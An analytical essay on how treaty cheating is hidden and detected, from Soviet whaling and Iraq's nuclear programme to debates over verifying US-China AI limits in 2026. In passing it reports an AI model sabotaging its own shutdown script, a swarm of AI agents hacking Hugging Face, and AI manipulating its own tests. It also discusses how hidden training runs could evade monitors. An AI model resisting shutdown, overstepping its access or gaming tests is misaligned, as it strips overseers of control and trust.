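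Undiscovered violations, by contrast, make cheating look rarer than it is. A researcher counting kept promises in 1988 would probably have included Iraq's promise not to seek nuclear weapons, and would not have known that official figures omitted most of the humpback whales Soviet fleets had killed in the Antarctic. There may be similar cases today. Since nobody knows how many, nobody can say whether the known violations make cheating look more or less common than it is.

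*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, but not armies or air forces, because foreign spies could easily see a battleship under construction. If governments mostly sign limits they can check, a good record of compliance is weak evidence of how they would treat a limit that is hard to check.

How common violations appear depends on whether one counts treaties or parties. Suppose each party to a treaty has a 1 per cent chance of violating it at some point. With 100 parties acting independently, the chance that at least one will violate it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With two parties it is about 2 per cent. Koch and colleagues could therefore be right that few treaties escape violation, even if most governments keep their word.

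Past conduct is a better guide when the same leaders face the same temptation. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave inspectors a false declaration in 1992. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for energy and economic aid. Inspectors could confirm that its declared plants had stopped, but North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment elsewhere. In 2005 it promised again to give up its weapons, and a year later it tested one. A prediction of further cheating would have been right about North Korea, but the same prediction about Iraq proved wrong in 2003.

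A change of leaders can make a country's past record less informative. The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible (New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026). Gorbachev's rise supports her argument, though his denials about biological weapons show that a new leader may also conceal an old violation.

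A government's attitude to a treaty may predict cheating better than its conduct under an unrelated one. Weimar Germany never accepted the Versailles limits as legitimate. Schneider quotes Russia's defence minister calling the INF Treaty a "mistake" and a "Cold War relic" in 2007, the year before Russia first flight-tested the banned missile.

### The four cases compared

In this table, "years hidden" runs from the start of the violation until outsiders had strong evidence of it.

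| Case | Motive | Years hidden | Checks in force | What exposed it | Strategic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | Meeting production targets | About 45 | National inspectors; foreign observers from 1972 | A Russian scientist's disclosure after the Soviet collapse | None militarily; severe damage to whale stocks |
| Soviet biological weapons | New weapons, and scientists' ambitions | About 14 | None | A defector | Serious for Europe and China, uncertain for the United States |
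| Krasnoyarsk radar | A cheaper site for an early-warning radar | About 2 | Satellites | Satellite photographs | Little militarily; it held up START |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Acquiring nuclear weapons | Nearly 10 | Inspection of declared sites | Defeat in war and the inspections that followed | Potentially large, but Iraq had no bomb by 1991 |

More checking did not always lead to faster discovery. Iraq accepted regular international inspections, yet it hid its programme about five times as long as the Soviet Union hid a radar monitored only by satellite. The radar was enormous and stood in the open, while inspectors in Iraq had no routine access to the relevant buildings. Whether a check works depends on whether it covers the place where a state would cheat.

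The routine checks uncovered only the radar. Negotiators cannot arrange for a defector, a war or the fall of a government to expose violations, but they could make it safer for scientists and officials to report them.

The motives for these violations also differed, and two of them, meeting production targets and using a cheaper site, had little to do with strategy. A government worried that another country will break a future treaty should therefore ask which of that country's officials would gain from a violation, as well as what its leaders intend.

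### What a clean inspection report is worth

Treaty partners can use a government's record to make a starting estimate of the chance that it is cheating. They should then revise that estimate using inspection results. Suppose the starting estimate is 30 per cent, an invented figure, and inspectors never accuse an honest state. Out of 100 such states, 30 cheat and 70 comply.

If inspectors catch half of the cheaters, the other 15 receive clean reports, as do all 70 honest states. The chance that a state with a clean report is cheating is 15 out of 85, or about 18 per cent. If inspectors catch nine in ten, only three cheaters receive clean reports, and the chance falls to 3 out of 73, or about 4 per cent. With a starting estimate p and a detection chance d, the formula is

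p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

A sceptic who starts at 60 per cent would end at about 43 per cent with the weaker inspections and 13 per cent with the stronger ones. The two observers start 30 percentage points apart, and the stronger inspections narrow the gap to about nine, so their disagreement about history matters less.

The detection chance must be the chance of catching the specific violation in question. The IAEA's clean reports on Iraq's declared fuel, for example, should have left any estimate of secret enrichment almost unchanged. Two independent inspections that each catch half of cheaters would reduce the 30 per cent estimate to about 10 per cent, but repeat visits in Iraq did not help much because inspectors kept returning to the same buildings.

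The assumption that inspectors never raise false alarms is also generous. If they catch half of the cheaters but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest states, about 19 per cent of their accusations are false when 30 per cent of states cheat. About two-thirds are false when only 5 per cent cheat. A government that overestimates how common cheating is will therefore trust accusations too readily.

### After detection

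Catching a violator does not help much if nothing happens next. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He developed the point in a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?" Iklé meant the title as a practical question, but Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, complains that opponents of arms control treat it as a rhetorical one.

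Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a violator for long, and he expected economic sanctions to fail without military measures. A "restorative" measure would return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the treaty. He thought this too weak, because the violator profits if it escapes detection and loses nothing if caught. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure would leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. The injured country might, for example, build more weapons than it would have built without a treaty. But that would be expensive and could speed up the arms race, so potential violators might doubt that the injured country would do it.

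A simple calculation makes the same point. Let G be the violator's gain if it escapes detection and L its loss if it is caught, both measured against staying honest. If the chance of detection is d, cheating pays on average when (1 − d)G is greater than dL, which means when

d < G / (G + L).

If the gain from cheating is four times the loss from being caught, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 80 per cent. This threshold falls to 50 per cent if the gain and loss are equal, and to 20 per cent if the loss is four times the gain. A purely restorative response leaves the loss close to zero and pushes the threshold towards 100 per cent, so almost no inspection system would be good enough.

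The calculation assumes that detection always brings the penalty. If the other parties acted on only half of the violations they detected, and the violator kept its gain the rest of the time, they would need to detect twice as many to deter cheating. When the gain from cheating equals the loss from the penalty, they would have to detect every violation. When the gain is four times the loss, even detecting every violation would not deter cheating.

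Wallop, drawing on Iklé, listed reasons why democracies might fail to act on a violation. Politicians may doubt that their evidence will convince the public, and those who supported the treaty may fear looking foolish. Politicians who admit that a rival is cheating also have to propose a more expensive defence policy. They usually have a negotiation they do not want to disrupt, and each ally can use another's hesitation as an excuse not to act. Roberts adds that in treaties with many parties, a violation may threaten only a few of them. In his example, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance.

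The American response to Russia's banned cruise missile largely supports this pessimism. Russia began flight tests in 2008, but the United States did not raise the matter with Moscow until May 2013. It announced the violation publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, by which time Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. Leaving was a restorative measure, since it mainly freed the United States to build similar weapons. The Krasnoyarsk case ended better, because the United States kept demanding the radar's removal and Gorbachev wanted a new treaty enough to agree.

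Both calculations treat a violation as all or nothing, although a state can cheat a little, or keep part of what it gained before anyone noticed. They also leave out breakout time, although detection is of little use once the weapon is finished. The first calculation holds the 30 per cent starting estimate fixed, although good inspection and a credible penalty should discourage some states from cheating.

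The second calculation also assumes that the same decision-maker receives the gain and suffers the loss. In the Soviet whaling industry, the people who gained by meeting the plan would have borne little of the harm from exposure, which would have fallen mostly on the country's reputation. A penalty against the state might have had little effect on these people unless the leadership passed it on.

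### When inspectors can learn too much

Better monitoring could solve many of these problems, but governments often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman argue that they often do so because monitoring would make them easier to attack, not because they plan to cheat. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

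Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. An agreement saves both the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can share those savings as a reward for compliance. When it has to rely on its own intelligence, an agreement is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

S is the total saving, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm before it succeeds. λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of an attempt. W − V is what the violator gains by succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and δ slightly reduces the value of anything that comes later. The left side is the reward the violator risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

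Suppose S is 10, W − V is 50 and k is 1, and ignore δ. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state needs to detect at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it needs to detect at least seven in eight. A technology that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Inspectors can raise τ, but what they learn may also help the watching state in a war. If it helps too much, that state may prefer to attack, so the watched state will refuse to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

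That conclusion depends on some convenient assumptions. In the model, monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false alarm, and everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming. But the Soviet Union built a large biological arsenal and kept its success secret for years. The model also assumes that the watching state will respond, though Iklé thought getting it to respond was the main difficulty.

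There is good historical evidence for the trade-off. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. In Iraq after 1991, the organisation that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, so he had reason to obstruct inspectors even when there were no weapons to find. Coe and Vaynman overstate this when they say Iraq had no other reason to refuse, since they also say Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. Still, a refusal is weak evidence of cheating if an honest government would also have refused.

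Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that INF inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave both sides' inspectors narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In March 1990 Soviet officials blocked the inspectors from X-raying missiles there, and the halt lasted ten days, until the two sides agreed on changes to the procedure.

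## Past cheating in the dispute over AI limits, 2023 to 2026

Writers on AI have drawn opposite conclusions from the Soviet biological weapons programme. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, including how states had broken them. They cited the Soviet programme as a reason to give an AI agreement much stronger verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has. In 2026, American sceptics cited the same programme as a reason not to make a binding agreement.

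When Wasil's group wrote, the United States and China were not close to signing any agreement on AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, but officials held only one round, in 2024. The question of cheating became more practical in May 2026, when President Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue at a summit in Beijing.

### The case against a binding agreement

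The R Street Institute published its warning against signing anything the week before that summit. It wanted the talks to resemble the Cold War hotline, which let Washington and Moscow communicate in a crisis without limiting their weapons. The United States and China could discuss shared concerns, set up emergency channels and work towards a common view of military AI. R Street feared that officials who wanted something to announce would agree to enforceable limits. It was especially wary of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, because it thought his department should not set technical norms for AI.

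Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July, oppose AI arms control altogether. They accuse China of planning to cheat, and argue that it wants limits to slow everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and the hardware that runs them. They want the United States to deny China and its allies advanced chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people, while American companies develop AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these areas has a half-life of five to ten years.

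Relying on export controls instead would also require checking. In their section on AI, which they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, Dodge and Hochberg describe a fraud case in Singapore over the true destination of servers containing restricted chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. To stop this evasion, American officials would have to track chips, and inspectors enforcing a limit on training compute would do much the same work. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's agreement, but they would not reduce the dangers of American models. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs.

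In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire is less opposed to an eventual agreement. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire says the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American restrictions on chip exports. McGuire concludes that China would not negotiate in good faith and would probably break any agreement it signed, since nobody could verify it.

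McGuire therefore recommends combining narrow talks on safety with "maximum pressure". The United States could extend its lead over China from about eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the gaps in its export controls. China would then have reason to want an agreement that limits American AI, and would be more likely to comply with it because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating.

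Pressure could also make cheating more tempting, because the further behind China is, the more it could gain by secretly catching up. If a wider American lead doubled both that gain and China's loss if caught, deterring cheating would require the same chance of detection as before. The gap has also been narrowing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that leading Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 9 per cent in May.

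### Testing the historical examples

The Soviet programme is R Street's strongest example, but the United States gave up less under the BWC than R Street suggests. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, so the United States would probably have had none even without it. R Street is also wrong to say that the countries keeping the treaty never saw the violation coming. The American government had formally accused the Soviet Union of it by 1984, although it did not learn the programme's full size until Pasechnik defected in 1989.

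A country that obeyed a limit on AI would give up much more than the United States did when Nixon renounced biological weapons. Those weapons were of doubtful value to a country that already had nuclear weapons, while the American and Chinese governments both consider AI essential to their economic and military power. If China secretly exceeded a limit that American companies obeyed, the United States would be giving up something it badly wanted. R Street's warning about one-sided restraint therefore applies better to AI than to biological weapons.

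R Street adds that South Africa and Iraq also secretly developed biological weapons. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but had not ratified it when it produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons before the Gulf War. It was therefore not yet a party, though a country that has signed a treaty is not supposed to defeat its purpose. The case against Iraq is stronger for the years after it ratified the convention in 1991, at the invitation of Resolution 687. It denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and it kept its main production plant at Al Hakam, which it said made animal feed. UN inspectors had the plant destroyed in 1996.

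South Africa is a better example because it ratified the convention in 1975 and started a secret programme, Project Coast, in 1981. But Project Coast was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and much of its biological work was meant to kill individual opponents of apartheid.

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that the rule of law makes democracies keep their treaties does not fit their own example of Versailles. Germany began rearming secretly under the democratic Weimar Republic, whose courts helped protect the secret. In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky because his magazine had revealed the army's forbidden work on military aircraft.

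The claim is more convincing for the United States today. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI. The Soviet biologists who complained about illegal whaling had no free press to turn to, but an American company that secretly broke an AI limit would have to worry about employees resigning and talking to reporters.

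### Soviet conduct as evidence about China

The Soviet cases are better evidence of what a one-party state can hide than of what China's leaders intend. Censorship and the security services helped the Soviet Union keep its biological weapons programme secret, and the Chinese government has similar powers. But the reasons for the Soviet violations were often local, so they are very weak evidence of whether a Chinese ministry would want to break an AI limit. The whaling fleets had production targets to meet, and the radar's planners wanted a site with better transport.

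China's own conduct would be a better guide. McGuire calls its record of keeping arms control commitments poor but gives no examples. In one possible example, China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among countries that export missile technology. The United States imposed sanctions the next year after concluding that China had sent M-11 missile parts to Pakistan, but China denied breaking its promise. In another, the State Department has said in several annual reports that it cannot tell whether China eliminated the biological weapons programme it is thought to have had.

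Neither example closely resembles an AI limit. The missile promise was political and covered exports, and the biological weapons charge is a suspicion about an old programme. China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so there is no record of how it has behaved under one.

McGuire has better evidence that China is reluctant to accept limits in the first place. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that expected to cheat easily would have less reason to worry about making such concessions.

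This reluctance is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's view that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Both accounts could be partly right if China likes international bodies and declarations but avoids verifiable limits. In July 2025, for example, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules to its own advantage.

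McGuire also accuses China of smuggling chips and of "distillation", which here means using the output of American models to copy their abilities. In September 2026 three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the charge "groundless". Even if the charge is true, the firms broke American companies' rules, not a promise by the Chinese government. It would still be a bad sign for an AI limit, because the same government would have to control the same firms.

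### The cases that the sceptics leave out

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the only one of the four documented cases that R Street, Dodge and Hochberg, or McGuire discusses. Dodge and Hochberg refer to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements but don't name the Krasnoyarsk radar. R Street mentions Iraq's biological weapons but not its nuclear programme, and none of the three papers mentions whaling.

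This matters because the BWC had no inspectors. The Soviet programme is a good argument against relying on an unchecked promise, but it does not show how a rival would behave under inspection. Iraq's nuclear programme would be better evidence for the sceptics, since Iraq allowed inspectors into Tuwaitha while enriching uranium in nearby buildings. Their opponents could cite Krasnoyarsk, where American satellites found the illegal radar before it worked and the Soviet Union eventually demolished it. The whaling case suggests that managers might break an AI limit to meet targets set by their superiors, even if the country gained little from it. All three papers overlook this danger.

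### Agreements that do not depend on trust

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, accepts that the United States and China do not trust each other, and doubts that they will soon agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. But she thinks neither would benefit from AI that escapes human control or enables a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, and that they could agree on how to avoid these outcomes.

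Wagman would have the two countries negotiate "when to brake" instead of a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, trying to manipulate its own tests in more sophisticated ways, or using unusually large amounts of computing power. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, each country would slow or pause certain kinds of development. She considers perfect verification impossible, so she aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that compliance is the better choice.

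This is a good answer to the argument that China intends to cheat, because a government that would like to cheat may still decide that it isn't worth the risk. But the proposal depends on finding a credible penalty. Wagman used to chair the Risk Group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are often more cautious about doing business with those countries, which puts pressure on small economies. The United States and China would be much harder to punish this way, so each would probably have to penalize the other itself.

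Wagman's brakes would also give governments a reason to underreport, because a country that reported a high figure would have to slow down. The whaling convention had the same weakness because it relied on reported catches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, who could produce more reliable figures. Wagman points out that this would solve the problem within a company but not between two rival governments.

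Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, focus more on what would persuade China to sign. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. If they are right, McGuire's plan has a serious problem, because the larger the American lead when negotiations began, the less willing China would be to accept limits that preserved it.

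A threat that persuades China to sign might not stop it from cheating later. If the United States dropped the threat in return for a signature, it would have to be willing to renew the threat after a violation, and China would have to believe that it was. The slow American response to Russia's banned cruise missile is a discouraging precedent.

### Chinese distrust of Washington

China also has reasons to doubt an American promise, though the sceptics treat cheating mainly as something China would do to the United States. Wagman points out that if Beijing restrained Chinese developers while believing that American companies were secretly advancing, it would have "every reason to defect".

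Recent Chinese complaints have focused on American aims. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, because the United States wants to increase its lead. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. It could therefore see an AI limit as another export control presented as a safety measure.

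American leaders have given China some grounds for this suspicion. In his September essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, Amodei wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. None of this broke a promise to China, but it would make it harder for an American negotiator to argue that a proposed limit was only about safety.

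Dodge and Hochberg say that the rule of law makes Americans obey treaties, but the United States can also leave them. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. In 2018 Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States left both agreements openly rather than cheating in secret. Even so, China might worry that it would slow its AI development for several years and a new American president would then cancel the agreement.

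China also could not assume that the US government knew everything American companies were doing. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An American company might exceed an AI limit by mistake or hide a violation from the US government, and China would have trouble telling either case from cheating by the government itself.

### Warning each other about incidents

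The two governments have so far chosen a less ambitious approach, in which each would warn the other about serious AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that this requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not "strategic mutual trust". Sun suggested that the governments name contacts, agree on categories of incident and set emergency procedures, so that they could establish the facts early in a crisis.

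Lonergan describes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and prevent accidental escalation. She notes that the planned dialogue and warning channel have no verification or enforcement, and would not restrain AI development in either country. The sceptics therefore have little reason to object to either measure. R Street had recommended much the same thing in May.

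A warning system can still fail if nobody uses it. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington said was an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the new system is easily achievable but questions whether the two countries will use it effectively. He also points out that it does not involve private companies. This omission is serious because the company running a model will often know about an incident before its government does.

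Some Chinese commentators want stricter rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the warning system cannot remain a verbal promise. It calls on the two countries to define "major risk" and decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to comply. Accepting these rules would bind China and expose it to penalties. But reporting incidents would burden China much less than limiting its AI development, and the article does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

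At a Brookings Institution event in October, American experts suggested smaller first steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the United States and China could first discuss incidents using public information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges, for example on how to test AI systems that may behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, according to China Daily. He said that such negotiations lacked data and that the two countries saw the risks differently.

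### The talks after the September 2026 summit

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September. National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, quotes the commerce ministry as saying they held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks. A few days later Trump received Xi at the White House. Their governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a separate channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November", while the Chinese foreign ministry expected it in November. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

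The governments gave few details over the next two months. On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning declined to give a date for the meeting and referred the question to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

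Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition over AI would not affect this agreement.

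By Bessent's account, the new promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire had thought nuclear weapons were probably the only military field where the two countries would accept such a restriction. But Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say how either country could check that the other was complying. The promise also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not prevent anyone from developing a more powerful model.

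It is unclear whether the planned November dialogue took place. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still listed the dialogue as due that month. Abiri suggests the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will also have trade to settle there, because their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

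## How a hidden breach of an AI limit would compare with the four cases

The R Street Institute bases its warning partly on the technical claim that a compliant AI research programme "is indistinguishable from one that violates the terms" of a treaty. If that were true of every kind of AI limit, an AI treaty would be no easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet programme would be a fair guide to what might happen.

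The claim is mostly right about research. Two laboratories can employ similar people to write similar code, and a visitor would struggle to tell which was working on something forbidden. But the claim is much weaker against a cap on training compute, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and the buildings, electricity and cooling to run them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, calls such a run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can produce evidence before the model is complete. However, Daley does not expect compute to remain a good thing to measure for ever.

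The chips are also hard to obtain secretly. Only three companies make the high-speed memory they need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Iraq's calutrons, by contrast, used old, published technology. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no country could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. But China has a growing chip industry, which foreign inspectors could not monitor without Chinese cooperation.

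### How much a cheater would have to hide

Researchers use the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, as a unit of computing power. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak rate, a thousand of them would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. With a little more for cooling, a thousand chips would need roughly 1.4 megawatts.

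A developer would need 100,000 chips and about 140 megawatts of power to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 29 days. The table extends the example to other run sizes.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips for a 29-day run | Power | What outsiders could probably see | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | A building with ordinary cooling equipment | Iraq's secret buildings at Tuwaitha |
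| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 MW | Unusually heavy cooling equipment | Iraq's plant at Tarmiya |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 MW | A very large site with its own power infrastructure | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | One or more sites using as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces | The Krasnoyarsk radar |

Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can still pick out most sites with about 10,000 H100s. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it would have cooling towers or large chillers typical of a much bigger building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

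The evidence for these cut-offs is thin. Much of it comes from Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, though a government trying to hide a site would make their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

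A violator who used only 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Under a high limit, a violator would therefore have to choose between a site that is easy to see and a run too slow to be useful.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. R Street's objection is fairly strong against the lowest of these limits and weak against the highest. But a low limit leaves a wider margin of safety if nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

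### Lawful data centres as cover

Satellites can find a large data centre without showing what its chips are doing. A data centre that is training a forbidden model may look the same as one that is answering customers' questions with an old model, whereas the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to judge from its design. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts AI chips with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. Unlike an inspector who finds sarin, one who finds AI chips has to work out what they are for before concluding that there has been a violation.

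An AI company could hide a forbidden run among a lot of genuine business, which would be better cover than Biopreparat's small share of civilian work provided.

Inspectors inside the building could learn more. According to Scher and colleagues, training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore have the owner install slow connections at a site meant only to run existing models.

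Checking the computation itself is harder. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists several measures, any one of which might give confidence that chips declared for running models were not doing much training. One is to account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation. Its author knew of no prototype that met the required standards.

Even that would leave room to break a low limit undetected. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5 per cent would be equivalent to 5,000 chips. They could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, but would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶.

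Declared sites also have a very short breakout time. If the owner of 100,000 chips broke the treaty by using all of them, the site could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Iraq's crash plan of 1990 also relied on acting between inspections, but its scientists expected to need months. Inspectors who came twice a year, as they did at Tuwaitha, would have almost no chance of interrupting a seven-hour run, so an AI limit would need continuous monitoring at large sites.

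AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad access to the premises and could read internal messages, code and records of how staff used the chips. Many companies already keep such records. Inspectors who worked in a lab every day would be much harder to mislead than the experts who made short visits to Biopreparat in 1991, but they would have to understand what they saw. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

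### Chips at undeclared sites

To train a model at an undeclared site, as Iraq enriched uranium at undeclared sites, a government would first need chips that other governments had not counted. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million, or 5 per cent of the total, would remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

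Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's map of individual sites covered an estimated 15 per cent of delivered AI computing power in November 2025. Epoch AI relies on public sources and focuses on the largest data centres, so governments with access to sales records and classified satellites could probably find many more.

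*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests other sources, including infrared images and records from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment. Inspectors could then visit the suspicious sites. The paper also warns that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small clusters, each of which would be harder to find than one large one.

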